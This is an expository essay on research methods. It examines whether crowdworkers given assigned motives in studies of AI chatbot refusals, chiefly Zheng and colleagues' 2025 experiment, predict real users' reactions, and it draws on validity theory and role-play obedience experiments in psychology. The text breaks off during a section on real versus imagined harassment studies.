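# How well role-played intentions predict real users' judgments in studies of AI safety behaviour

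## Assigned and held intentions, and what validity means here

Developers train AI chatbots to decline some requests, and researchers study how users react. In some studies, the researchers tell participants what to want. In one, a paid volunteer reads "You are collecting information to impersonate someone else" and then sees a chatbot decline to answer a question about which documents verify a person's identity. The volunteer rates their frustration from 1 (not at all frustrated) to 7 (extremely frustrated), and the wording of the rating question suggests that they think about feeling blocked from their goal.

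The volunteer probably has no such goal. Their pay does not depend on the chatbot's reply, and a few minutes later they may read that they are a humorist collecting jokes for a coffee table book. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios like these to 480 people in the United States, each of whom rated eight exchanges. A developer can learn more from the ratings the more closely they match those a real impersonator or humorist would give.

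An **assigned intention** is a goal or motive the researcher tells a participant to adopt. A **held intention** is a goal or motive a person has independently of the study. The question throughout is how well judgments made under assigned intentions predict those made under held ones.

The judgments usually concern a **refusal strategy**, the way an AI declines a request. A bare refusal states only that the chatbot cannot answer. A refusal with reasons also explains why, and a redirection offers help with a safer, related topic. In **partial compliance**, the chatbot gives general information but no actionable detail, and does not say that it is refusing. For example, a chatbot asked about identity documents might explain why institutions check identity without naming any document.

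### Why researchers assign intentions

People with harmful aims rarely volunteer for research on them, and the few who do have good reason to lie about their aims. Researchers therefore usually recruit **crowdworkers**, people paid to take part in studies through an online platform such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk, and give them a written aim to role-play.

Real stakes would also raise ethical problems. A study that gave full chatbot answers to a random half of a group of determined fraudsters would help some of them commit fraud. Zheng and colleagues screened every reply for harmful content and phrased the queries neutrally, so that the question about identity documents could equally come from a notary preparing for a signing. These precautions were sensible, but they also meant that the refusals withheld little information useful to a fraudster.

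The third reason is that assigning motives at random separates their effects from other differences between people. People who hold a harmful intention probably differ from other users in age, in experience with chatbots and in how often a chatbot has refused their requests. If real impersonators were more frustrated than real notaries, any of these differences might be the cause. According to Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), random assignment removes selection bias by definition and leaves only chance differences between groups. Zheng and colleagues achieved something similar by giving every participant four benign and four malicious motives, so that the same people gave both sets of ratings.

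Assigned intentions have spread beyond studies of refusals. A **human uplift study** measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task, and governments worry most about tasks like making a biological weapon. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) proposes paying participants to emulate the motivation of a malicious actor.

### Reading, answering, acting and remembering

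Researchers can present an intention to a participant in several ways. A **vignette** is a short written description of a situation, which the participant reads and judges. The participant can do this as an outsider, for example by judging whether a chatbot acted appropriately when it refused to answer a fraudster's question about identity documents. Answering in a role is more demanding, because the text says "you are" and the participant has to report somebody else's feelings. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues is of this type. Participants picked topics that interested them, but the researchers had written the queries and generated the replies in advance.

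Acting in a role means working towards the assigned goal, for instance by typing one's own requests and trying again after a refusal. This effort can cause some real frustration even when the goal is not the participant's own. A **role-play design** is a study in which participants either answer or act as if they were someone else or wanted something else.

A participant who describes the last time a chatbot refused them had a held intention at the time, but the researcher learns only what the participant remembers and is willing to mention. Someone who once tried to commit identity theft, for example, will probably describe a different refusal.

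### Construct, internal and external validity

Shadish and colleagues define validity as the approximate truth of an inference, and they treat it as a property of inferences only, never of designs or methods. On this view, role-play studies are neither valid nor invalid in themselves, because the same study can support one conclusion well and another hardly at all.

*Construct validity* is how well the general terms researchers use to describe a study match what they did. Shadish and colleagues give the example of research on drunk drivers that compared jail with milder penalties such as fines. Jail did not reduce reoffending. Researchers accepted that finding but began to ask whether drivers experience jail as the more severe punishment. Assigned intentions raise a similar question. If people told to be impersonators rate a refusal the same way as people told to be notaries, then either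 motive does not affect the rating or the one-sentence instruction did not give them a motive.

**Role adoption** is how far a participant answers from the assigned point of view. A **manipulation check** measures whether an experimental condition had its intended effect on participants, for example by asking how much they wanted the information. Zheng and colleagues confirmed that participants saw the refusals as less compliant than full answers, but wrote that they could not confirm that participants kept to the assigned perspective.

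*Internal validity* concerns whether the treatment caused the observed difference. Suppose a researcher assigns half the participants a malicious motive, and those who find it distasteful close the browser. The people who remain in that half are more tolerant than those in the other half, so a difference in ratings may reflect who stayed rather than the motive. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because participants drop out after they are assigned.

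*External validity* is how far a result holds for people, settings, treatments and outcomes other than those studied. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* gives an example in *4.4.1 Validity*. In an experiment with 300 homes in California, households that were told how their electricity use compared with their neighbours', with a hand-drawn emoticon showing approval or disapproval, cut their use by 5%. A company then posted printed versions to customers of ten utilities. Across 600,000 households the reduction was 1.7%, and in 101 later experiments with some 8 million more households it was smaller still. Both later sets of experiments still found a reduction on average, but it was less than half the size of the original.

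The scheme's fourth type, statistical conclusion validity, concerns whether variables are related and how strongly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies all four types to trials of AI with human participants. It notes that strength in one does not make up for weakness in another, so a well-run experiment with a poorly chosen outcome measure yields "a credible answer to the wrong question".

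### Four kinds of claim

The conclusions that people draw from role-play studies fall into four kinds. Let each measured rating be the real rating plus some error.

A *level* is a claim such as "users with harmful aims rate this refusal 3 out of 7". The total error in role-played ratings shifts the level by the same amount. To support a level, a researcher needs ratings from people who hold the intention, or good grounds for thinking that every source of error is small.

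A claim about a *difference* between responses might be that a bare refusal causes 2 points more frustration than partial compliance. If both ratings carry the same error *b*, it cancels out: (*x* + *b*) − (*y* + *b*) = *x* − *y*. Participants who exaggerate all their feelings by half a point therefore don't change the difference. The researcher must still show that the error is about equal for both responses, which is a weaker requirement than showing that there is no error. A participant who guesses that the study is about the rudeness of bare refusals, for example, will overstate the frustration caused by the bare refusal alone, and that error won't cancel out.

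A *ranking* gives only an order, for example that users mind partial compliance less than a bare refusal. It can be right even if the ratings have unequal errors, as long as those errors are too small to reverse the difference. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) cites work that uses separate estimators for generalizing the size of an effect and its sign. The electricity reports were right about the sign but not the size. Rankings are most reliable for responses whose ratings are far apart, and two refusal strategies with nearly equal ratings could easily reverse order among real users. The best evidence for a ranking is the same order across varied samples and tasks, including at least one with held intentions.

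An *interaction* means that the difference between responses depends on something else, here the motive. "Motive does not matter" therefore means that impersonators and notaries prefer partial compliance to a bare refusal by the same margin. The interaction is the difference between their two margins, and incomplete role adoption shrinks it. Suppose a share *a* of a participant's answer comes from the assigned point of view and the remaining 1 − *a* from their own. Their own view is the same whichever motive they have just read, so it cancels out when the motives are compared, leaving *a* times the contrast that a fully absorbed participant would show. If *a* is 0.3, a real contrast of 1 point shrinks to 0.3, and if *a* is zero, motive appears not to matter even if it does.

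Shadish and colleagues advise asking whether any threat to validity works in the same direction as the finding, since only then can it explain the finding away. Weak role adoption tends to make motive appear not to matter, so it is a serious rival explanation for a finding that motive has no effect. It is less of a threat to a finding that motive does matter, because it would have tended to hide that effect.

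A study may also be too small to show that motive matters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a study large enough to detect a moderate overall effect but with only a 10% chance of detecting a plausible difference in that effect between novices and experts. A claim that motive makes no difference therefore needs a manipulation check showing that participants really adopted their roles, and an estimate precise enough to rule out any interaction large enough to matter.

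### The gap as a sum of four steps

Take one effect: the extra frustration that a bare refusal causes, compared with partial compliance, in someone who wants to impersonate another person. Write E₀ for the effect as a role-play study measures it and E₄ for the effect among people who hold that intention, in real use. Between them lie three quantities that nobody observes directly. E₁ is what the same participants would show if their guesses about the researcher had no influence. E₂ is what they would show if they also answered wholly from the assigned point of view, and E₃ if, in addition, they stood to gain or lose what a real user does. Then

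E₀ − E₄ = (E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + (E₂ − E₃) + (E₃ − E₄).

This is a telescoping identity, which holds for any values because each intermediate quantity is added once and subtracted once. It is useful because each bracket represents a separate source of error.

A **demand effect** (E₀ − E₁) is a change in participants' answers caused by their guess at what the researcher expects or approves of. Shadish and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig, who suggested in 1933 that participants might guess what an experimenter is studying and try to supply the wanted results. They also cite Martin Orne's later work showing that participants can infer from cues in an experiment what behaviour the researcher expects, and evidence that participants worry about evaluation and try to appear competent and psychologically healthy. A malicious role could shift answers in either direction.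 One participant might exaggerate the frustration of a thwarted criminal, while another might be reluctant to seem angry that a chatbot would not help with identity theft.

*Incomplete role adoption* (E₁ − E₂) can arise when a participant drifts back to their own point of view. They do not need the information, so a vague answer and a flat refusal may feel much the same to them.

*Missing stakes* (E₂ − E₃) produce what economists call hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when something depends on it. This bias can arise even when nothing else changes. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* addresses the case in which experimental and real-world effects diverge for the same individuals, treatments and outcomes. For refusals, the direction of the bias is hard to guess. Stakes should make a bare refusal more annoying, but someone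 who needs the information will also notice that partial compliance contains nothing usable, while a reader who doesn't need it can overlook this.

The difference E₃ − E₄ comes from studying *different people*. Crowdworkers may be unusually comfortable with technology, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* predicts that most uplift studies will rely on college students. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that when studies use experts instead, employees of AI companies may have more technical skill than many of the attackers they stand in for.

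The table works the identity through once. All the numbers are invented.

| Quantity | Condition | Effect, in scale points | Error removed in reaching this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₀ | The study as run | 2.0 | |
| E₁ | No demand effects | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| E₂ | Full role adoption as well | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| E₃ | Real stakes as well | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| E₄ | People who hold the intention | 2.3 | +0.1 |

The gap is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3, so the study understates the real effect by 0.3 points. The two largest errors, demand effects and incomplete role adoption, cancel exactly. If a researcher hid the study's purpose well enough to eliminate demand effects and changed nothing else, the study would measure 1.5. That is 0.8 below the real value, so the better design would give a worse prediction. A study can also land close to the truth because its errors happen to offset each other, but there is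 no reason to expect them to do so with another refusal strategy or another motive.

The size of each step also depends on the order of removal. Real stakes might draw participants into the role, in which case a researcher who added stakes first would attribute to them part of what is listed under role adoption in the table. Shadish and colleagues similarly note that biases in general can add or multiply, and that the net bias is difficult to estimate in practice.

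Few studies measure more than one step. An experiment that varies only what participants believe about the researcher's wishes provides evidence about E₀ − E₁. A **known-groups comparison**, which compares people told to act as members of a group with real members of that group, can capture several steps together without separating them. If the real members, like the role-players, answer a questionnaire with nothing at stake, the comparison leaves out most of the error from missing stakes. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) distinguishes *convergent* validity, where different methods of measuring the same thing agree with each other, from *criterion* validity, where a method agrees with an outside standard such as observed choices. Ten role-play studies that agree with one another have convergent validity, but they may all share the same error.

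## Experiments that assign users a motive and measure reactions to AI refusals

Zheng and colleagues varied what the user wanted, which earlier researchers measuring reactions to AI refusals had not done. They concluded that a user's motive has a negligible effect on how a refusal feels, that the form of the refusal matters far more, and that developers should therefore improve refusals rather than try to detect intent. This result would be convenient, because a chatbot can seldom tell why someone is asking, but the published tables support the finding about form better than the finding about motive.

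### One query with two motives

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write queries that look harmless on their own, each with a benign and a malicious motive. One query was "What methods are commonly used to prevent network intrusions?" Under the benign motive, the participant is an IT specialist whose employer wants a more secure network. Under the malicious motive, the participant is trying to hack into corporate networks and wants to know the usual defences to get around them. The study used 20 such queries, five each on dangerous or sensitive topics, offensive language, false information and privacy.

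GPT-4o also wrote five replies to every query: a full answer, a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection and partial compliance. The researchers count partial compliance as a refusal, although it is meant to look cooperative.

Each participant used four chatbots, one for each category. For each chatbot, they picked two topics from a list of five and saw one query on each, one with a benign motive and the other with a malicious motive, in random order. After each reply, they answered ten questions on 7-point scales, including ones about helpfulness, frustration, ethical appropriateness and willingness to use the chatbot again. The study collected ratings of 3,840 exchanges. A session of eight exchanges took 15 minutes on average, so participants typically had less than two minutes per exchange to take on a new identity, read the exchange and answer the questions.

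In the aligned condition, which included about half of the participants, the chatbots answered benign requests in full and refused malicious ones. In the misaligned condition, the chatbots refused the IT specialist and helped the hacker. Every participant saw each refusal strategy once, and the researchers rotated the pairings so that each strategy appeared equally often in every category.

Each participant played both roles but met refusals in only one of them. Comparing refused hackers with refused IT specialists therefore means comparing two separate groups of about 240 people. The groups differ in more than motive, because the people who met refusals in benign roles had just watched the same chatbots help people with malicious aims.

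### What the ratings showed

Compared with a full answer, a bare refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points, a refusal with reasons by 2.31, a redirection by 2.27 and partial compliance by only 1.11. Satisfaction followed a similar pattern, falling by 3.45 points for a bare refusal and 1.41 for partial compliance. Participants liked the full answer best in both roles, even when their assigned motive was harmful. Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models of the time and found that they rarely used partial compliance. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked it last among the refusals.

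Motive seemed to explain almost none of the variation in ratings. The researchers report its effect as eta squared (η²), the proportion of variation in a rating associated with a given factor. For motive, η² was 0.023 for helpfulness and 0.001 or less for the other six ratings, including frustration and satisfaction. For a factor called alignment, it was as high as 0.733.

The paper uses "alignment" both for the condition researchers assigned to each participant and, in this analysis, for the participant's own rating of how far the reply matched "expectations regarding how much and what information should be shared". Participants rated alignment and satisfaction on the same page of questions, after reading the reply. Someone who liked a reply probably rated it highly on both, and the two ratings correlate at 0.85. The large η² for alignment is therefore weak evidence that meeting expectations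 causes satisfaction.

The analysis also distorts the result for motive. It holds constant the alignment rating and the ratings of how far the chatbot complied and how far it should have complied. The researchers told participants to take the stated motivation into account when giving the last of these ratings. Suppose a participant playing a hacker thinks the chatbot ought to refuse, and is less annoyed when it does. The motive has lowered their frustration by changing their expectations, but holding expectations constant removes this part of the effect. Similarly, a study of whether smoking shortens lives would underestimate the effect if it compared only smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs.

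### Opposite effects that cancel out

The figures are also near zero because the malicious role made participants rate refusals better and full answers worse, and these effects nearly cancel in an average over all replies.

Zheng and colleagues used a regression that let the effect of each refusal strategy depend on the motive, and they reached a different conclusion. Combining a malicious motive with a bare refusal added 0.54 points of frustration, and combining that motive with partial compliance added 0.99. They inferred that people in the malicious role reacted more negatively to refusals than people in the benign role, and that detecting intent accurately still has substantial value.

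The inference about reactions doesn't follow. Two motives and five replies make ten combinations, and each occurs in only one condition. For instance, a refused hacker is always in the aligned condition, and a refused IT specialist is always in the misaligned one. The regression has eleven coefficients, including one for the condition, and ten averages cannot determine them all. Many sets of coefficients therefore fit the data equally well, and the software reports one of them. The coefficient reported as 0.54 could be negative in another set.

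Adding up the coefficients gives the predicted rating for each combination, which is the same in every set. For example, moving from the benign to the malicious role changes frustration with a bare refusal by −0.34 (the general coefficient for a malicious motive) and +0.54 (the coefficient for the combination), and removes the 0.69 points for the misaligned condition. The total is −0.34 + 0.54 − 0.69 = −0.49, so participants were about half a point *less* frustrated by a bare refusal in the malicious role.

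The table gives the average ratings that result from the published coefficients, assuming equal numbers of participants in the two conditions.

| Reply | Frustration, benign role | Frustration, malicious role | Satisfaction, benign role | Satisfaction, malicious role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Redirection | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
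| Refusal with reasons | 4.8 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Bare refusal | 5.4 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Participants in the malicious role were 0.33 points less satisfied with full answers and 0.37 points more satisfied with refusals, averaged over the four strategies. Every participant saw four of each, so the average effect of motive on satisfaction was only 0.02 points.

A simpler regression by Zheng and colleagues, with no surplus coefficient, shows the same pattern for ethical appropriateness. Participants judged refusals 0.45 points more appropriate in the malicious role than in the benign role, and full answers 0.31 points less appropriate. The researchers attribute most of these differences to the condition and almost none to motive. But each condition is just a motive combined with a refusal or a full answer, so the effect of condition is also an effect of motive.

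These effects are small compared with those of the refusal strategy, and participants in both roles liked partial compliance best of the refusals. However, a bare refusal caused 1.97 points more frustration than partial compliance in the benign role and 1.52 points more in the malicious role. This difference of 0.45 points, almost a quarter of the benign margin, is an interaction between role and refusal strategy that would have to be ruled out to claim that motive doesn't change how users react to refusals. The paper gives no standard error for the difference, so some or all of it may be due to chance.

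The effects go in the direction one would expect from onlookers. A person who disapproves of hacking may be glad that the chatbot turned the hacker away and uneasy when it helped. The questionnaire item on how well the reply "balanced being helpful with avoiding potential harms" encouraged this point of view. It is harder to see why an actual hacker would be more satisfied with a bare refusal than an IT specialist would. Perhaps hackers expect refusals and mind them less. Or perhaps the refusals in benign roles looked worse because the same chatbots had helped people with malicious aims. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

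### What the researchers checked

To test their materials, the researchers recruited 672 annotators to read queries together with their motives and label each pair benign, malicious or ambiguous. Six annotators labelled each pair, and the researchers required at least five of them to agree. Of 280 candidate queries, 45 qualified, and the researchers chose the study's 20 queries from these. Readers therefore recognise the malicious motives as malicious, but a participant assigned such a motive can recognise it without sharing it.

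In a further check, the type of reply accounted for about half of the variation in how compliant participants thought the chatbot had been (η² = 0.516). They rated a bare refusal 4.18 points less compliant than a full answer, and partial compliance 1.34 points less, so they evidently read the replies and noticed when the chatbot refused.

Neither check measures role adoption, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Failed adoption is easier to see when participants have to act. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) describes a simulation that teaches older adults about online fraud and assigned some of them to help a simulated victim. Some of these helpers thought the victim was a scammer, even after the researchers had repeatedly explained the roles. One participant recalled telling the victim, "I don't know, I won't get involved." Participants who only give ratings on a scale can ignore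 their role just as completely without anyone noticing.

### Rival explanations for the weak effect of motive

A user's motive may have little effect on how they rate a refusal. A curt refusal is unhelpful whatever the user intended, and most people probably dislike it for similar reasons. If so, real hackers and real IT specialists would give similar ratings, and the small differences in the table would be due to chance or moral disapproval.

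Alternatively, motive may matter but few participants may have adopted the roles. If a share *q* of them did and the rest ignored the motive, an average effect of *d* points among the adopters shrinks to *qd* points across the whole sample.

Answers that are only partly in role shrink the measured effect in the same way, so researchers cannot tell from the average whether a few people adopted the role fully or everyone adopted it slightly. A measured effect of 0.3 points could come from a true effect of 0.3 with full adoption, 0.6 with 50% adoption, or 1.0 with 30% adoption.

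Weak adoption also makes effects harder to detect. The number of participants a study needs grows with 1/*q*², where *q* is the adoption rate, so a study with 30% adoption needs about 11 times as many as one with full adoption. Zheng and colleagues calculated that 480 people would be enough to detect small effects. If they assumed full adoption, a study with 30% adoption would need more than 5,000.

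The same arithmetic gives a rough test of how secure the finding about partial compliance is. It assumes that people who ignore their role, like those in the benign role, find a bare refusal 1.97 points more frustrating than partial compliance. The malicious role reduced this margin by 0.45 points on average, and under this assumption the whole reduction comes from people who adopted the role. If 30% did so, their margin shrank by 0.45 / 0.3 = 1.5 points, leaving 0.47. If only about 23% did, their margin disappeared. Dilution could therefore make the advantage of partial compliance among malicious users look much larger than it is, but it would have to be severe to hide a reversed ranking.

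This reasoning assumes that people who don't adopt the role ignore the motive. If they judge the refusal as onlookers, the motive changes their ratings by *m*, and the study measures *qd* + (1 − *q*)*m*. For example, a refusal might frustrate people who adopt the malicious role by 1.0 point more than it would in the benign role (*d* = 1.0), but frustrate the others by 0.8 points less because they approve of refusing a hacker (*m* = −0.8). At 30% adoption (*q* = 0.3), the study would find a difference of 0.3 − 0.56 = −0.26 points. The observed difference, averaged over the four refusal strategies, is −0.28. These inputs are invented and many others would fit, but the example shows that weak adoption can reverse the sign of an effect as well as shrink it.

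The queries may also have been too mild for motive to matter. The instructions told GPT-4o to avoid extreme or overtly harmful content and to make the benign and malicious scenarios as similar as possible. In one malicious scenario, a user writing a speech against vaccines asks "How do vaccines work?" In another, a user advertising a fad diet asks about the benefits of a balanced diet. A chatbot that declines to discuss a balanced diet seems broken whoever is asking, and the advertiser can find the information elsewhere in seconds.

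Even the full answers may have been of little use to the malicious characters, in which case a refusal withheld little from them. Participants rated full answers 0.63 points less helpful in the malicious role, the largest effect of motive on any rating of those answers. A possible explanation is that a standard account of how vaccines work does little for someone who wants to lie about them.

Mild queries probably favour partial compliance too, because a general reply to a general question about diet leaves out very little. Someone trying to hack into a particular network would get nothing they need from a general reply about network security.

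A researcher could separate these explanations by asking participants how much they wanted the information and by including queries whose answers are worth more to the malicious character. If motive had no effect even among people who wanted a valuable answer, motive would probably be irrelevant. If its effect grew with how much they wanted the answer, the results would be better explained by participants only weakly adopting the assigned motive. People who get into a role easily may be unusual in other ways, so this would still be weaker evidence than ratings from people who actually have those intentions.

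### Refusals without an assigned motive

Two other studies, reported in *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), gave participants no motive and compared their ratings of four ways of denying a request. One study was about technical limitations and the other about social policy restrictions. Participants rated the baseline, a brief denial with no reasons, as the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated a diverting style.

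Zheng and colleagues adapted their redirection strategy from that work, but their participants found it about as frustrating as a refusal with reasons. A bare refusal was worst in both studies, but the results differ on how good redirection is. We would expect this if large differences carry over between studies and small ones don't. Both studies also predate most people's current experience of chatbots, which may have changed what users expect of a refusal.

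Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied refusals based on a lack of knowledge rather than caution about harm in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Participants clicked an arrow and watched a reply appear as if the AI were typing it, although the researchers had generated all the replies about four months earlier. Some replies were correct and others were hallucinations (plausible but false answers). The AI refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the condition. Some participants read only that the AI was unable to answer, while others also read that it had found too little or conflicting information.

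Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals. They rated hallucinations 0.82 points less accurate than correct answers on a 5-point scale, but still preferred them to refusals. Refusals without an explanation scored 1.23 to 1.24 out of 5 for satisfaction, close to the lowest possible rating. Explanations raised this to 1.91 when the AI refused two questions, but only to 1.41 when it refused four, and the second increase was not statistically significant.

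The participants had not asked these questions and had no use for the answers, yet they strongly disliked the refusals. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues could likewise have rated bare refusals low because the chatbot failed to do its job. The large effects of refusal strategy are therefore not evidence that anyone felt blocked from reaching an assigned goal.

Participants' lack of any real need for the answers may also explain why hallucinations did better than refusals. A false answer about medication does not harm a study participant, but it could harm a patient who acts on it. That patient has good reason to prefer a refusal if they suspect the answer is wrong. Nahar and colleagues accept that refusals may have different drawbacks when the stakes are higher.

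Their study also casts doubt on using ratings of single replies to predict whether users will leave. After all 18 questions, participants rated the AI on 13 items, including trust, usefulness and intention to use it again. The averages did not differ significantly among the five conditions. Only people who strongly disliked uncertainty gave clearly higher ratings to the AI that never refused, by 0.41 points out of 5. Zheng and colleagues asked about future use after every reply and found that a bare refusal lowered willingness by 2.98 points out of 7. Their chatbots refused half of all requests, which may explain some of the difference. But people may also say right after a refusal that they would abandon a chatbot, then change their minds several answers later.

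### Studies that begin with people's own needs

Other recent studies of refusals and related safeguards have drawn on participants' own needs. For *Beyond Compliance* (2026), creative writers each supplied three requests, along with the unfinished work that had prompted them, and read at least 18 refusals. The refusals were artificial, but the writers knew what help they had wanted. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' replies, also type their own requests.

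*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) began with a survey of 53 chatbot users and mental health professionals. Users whom a chatbot had refused while they were seeking support described what they had intended, what the chatbot replied and how they felt. The researchers also gave users scenarios that matched the kind of support they already sought from chatbots. These scenarios are a compromise between a vignette and a real need, because the situation is imaginary but the participant has been in one like it.

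In a survey for *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), participants read vignettes based on Reddit posts about using chatbots for emotional support. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year identified more strongly with every vignette than other participants did. An instruction that begins "you are" may therefore work best on people whose own situation is already close to the one it describes, who may be rare in a general sample of crowdworkers.

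Even when participants have a real need, their ratings may be a poor guide to what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a personal issue of their own with a chatbot that took their side. Labels that warned about the chatbot's flattery changed how they saw it but not how much it influenced them.

All these participants had needs they could discuss with a researcher. Assigned motives are hardest to replace when users' aims are harmful, which is also when their accuracy is most in doubt.

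Assigned roles are easier to justify when a study measures the chatbot's behaviour rather than users' reactions. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), participants played fictional clients. They rephrased scripted statements, such as having lost a job or once having come close to suicide, and sent them to a chatbot one at a time. They were told not to adjust their messages to its replies. The researchers could learn how the chatbot responds to a message about hopelessness without the participants feeling hopeless, although a person in crisis might word that message differently.

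## Psychology experiments that compare imagined with real involvement

From the 1960s to the 1980s, social psychologists disputed whether volunteers who play an assigned role and know that the situation is fake can stand in for people who believe it is real. Other researchers have since compared people who went through an event with people who only imagined the same event. Their results show how much people's answers depend on having something at stake.

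### Role-playing as a replacement for deception

The dispute was about experiments that deceived their participants. In the best known, Stanley Milgram told each participant that he was helping to study how punishment affects learning. An experimenter then ordered him to shock a supposed fellow volunteer for every wrong answer, in steps of 15 volts up to 450. The fellow volunteer was an actor who screamed on cue and received no shocks. In one version, 26 of 40 men (65%) went to 450 volts. Educated people whom Milgram asked for predictions had expected most participants to disobey.

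*Human use of human subjects* (Kelman, 1967) criticised deception in experiments and proposed role-playing as a promising alternative. Volunteers would know what they were agreeing to, and researchers could use their willingness to cooperate instead of trying to bypass it. The psychologist Don Mixon compared the method to theatre, where everyone present helps to produce an illusion. He also thought social situations follow rules that people can discover by taking on a role.

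Jonathan Freedman objected in 1969 that role players only report what people think they would do. He saw this as a return to a time when "intuition and consensus took the place of data". Milgram's forecasters illustrate the danger of relying on consensus, because they largely agreed with one another and were wrong.

The two sides often had different methods in mind. In *passive* role-playing, participants only answer questions about a situation described to them, while in *active* role-playing they act in it, usually with props and other people. Freedman mainly attacked the passive kind, and Movahedi (1977), in *Role Playing*, notes that both sides agreed the passive kind was no substitute for an experiment. Mixon himself showed how easily passive answers change. He moved the predicted rate of obedience in Milgram's experiment from zero to 90% by rewording the description.

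The refusal experiment by Zheng and colleagues is mostly passive, since participants could not respond to the refusal. It described each motive in only one sentence, and Mixon's result suggests that different sentences might have produced different ratings.

Geller's *A Role-Playing Simulation of Obedience* (1975) reviews early attempts to replace deception with role play, which had mixed results. In a conformity experiment by Willis and Willis (1970), role players reproduced the obvious finding that people conform more to someone who seems competent. They did not reproduce a subtler interaction, although role players in a later experiment did. Horowitz and Rothschild (1970) compared volunteers who knew every detail of the procedure with volunteers who knew only that the researchers would mislead them. Only the second group behaved like deceived participants. Studies of AI refusals that assign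 participants a motive resemble the first group's condition, because participants know the motive is invented.

Arthur Miller reviewed this work in 1972 and thought it very unlikely that role-playing could replace deception. He also warned against assuming that identical results have identical causes. Joel Cooper argued in *American Psychologist* in 1976 against replacing deception. *Lying in the Laboratory* cites him for the argument that deception gives a laboratory situation more impact.

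Supporters of active role-playing replied that their participants did feel the impact, since some trembled or laughed nervously. Movahedi accepted that role players can become tense or angry, but doubted that this was conclusive. A role player who presses a lever on command may be obeying the experimenter or doing what he thinks an actor in that part should do. The same doubt applies to a participant who reports frustration while playing a fraudster.

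### A role-played obedience experiment

Geller tested active role-playing under the conditions most likely to make it work. Milgram supervised the dissertation and lent the original equipment. Geller recruited men through New York newspapers, paid them $4 each and told them that the shocks were fake. The actor playing the learner told them that his screams would be fake too, and each man had to explain the plan in his own words. Everyone then stayed in role for about 20 minutes, with the participants playing themselves without a script.

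Ninety-one men each took part in one of three versions of the experiment. In the baseline, the experimenter stayed in the room. In the second, he left and gave his orders by telephone, and in the third, the learner agreed to take part only if he could stop when he wanted. Two judges watched videotapes and rated how involved each man seemed. The table gives the percentage who went to 450 volts, with separate figures for the most and least involved thirds of the role players.

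| Version | Milgram's deceived participants | All role players | Most involved | Least involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 65% | 52% | 50% | 70% |
| Orders by telephone | 22.5% | 33% | 22% | 56% |
| Learner may stop | 40% | 50% | 40% | 70% |

The three versions ranked in the same order among role players as among Milgram's participants, and none of the percentages for the whole group differed significantly from his. But the groups were too small to show that the methods are equivalent. In the baseline, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in obedience rates runs from 36 percentage points lower among role players than among deceived participants to 10 points higher.

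The differences between versions were also smaller among the role players. When the experimenter left the room, obedience fell by 42.5 percentage points in Milgram's study but only by about 18 in Geller's. The learner's condition reduced it by 25 points in Milgram's study and by about 2 in Geller's. Chance could explain these gaps, but we would also expect them if some of the men had not adopted the role.

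Geller thought the least involved men obeyed because they knew nobody was being hurt, so it made little difference to them where the experimenter was. He thought the most involved men responded to the experimenter's authority, and more of them defied him when he was out of sight. In the baseline, both groups might obey for different reasons, as Miller had warned.

The close match between the most involved men and Milgram's participants is the best evidence that role-playing can work, but each third contained only nine or ten men, so the 22% in the telephone version is two men out of nine. The judges also rated involvement from recordings of the behaviour that Geller wanted to explain, and a man arguing with the experimenter looks involved. Geller checked the ratings for the first three minutes alone and found that men who later refused already scored higher. This makes it less likely that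 the refusals influenced the judges, but an anxious man might both look involved early and refuse later.

Some of the men may also have been partly deceived, since about 19% were unsure during the session whether the shocks were real or believed they were. The judges had rated all but one of the few men who still had doubts afterwards as highly involved. Realistic props may therefore have worked partly by making people forget that the situation was fake, which a sentence on a screen is unlikely to do.

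Geller also tried to identify good role players without the judges. Acting students scored higher than science students on a questionnaire about role-playing ability, but the men's scores on it did not predict the judges' ratings. The men's own reports of their involvement correlated moderately with the judges' ratings in the baseline version (0.55) but hardly at all in the other two (0.07 and 0.05). Asking participants how absorbed they were may therefore be a poor manipulation check. Active role-playing does not remove the ethical problem either, because absorbed participants can suffer real distress, as some did in the Stanford prison experiment.

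### Harassment and racism, imagined and real

Geller's role players performed in a realistic setting. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) instead had 197 women read about a job interview and imagine being in it. The male interviewer asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable and whether women should wear bras to work. The researchers asked the women to write down how they would feel and how they would really respond, not how they should respond.

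The researchers then advertised a research assistant job and interviewed 50 women who applied. Male interviewers asked 25 of them the same three questions among ordinary ones. The other 25 heard questions that were equally surprising but not sexual, such as whether people found them morbid. A hidden camera recorded the interviews, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

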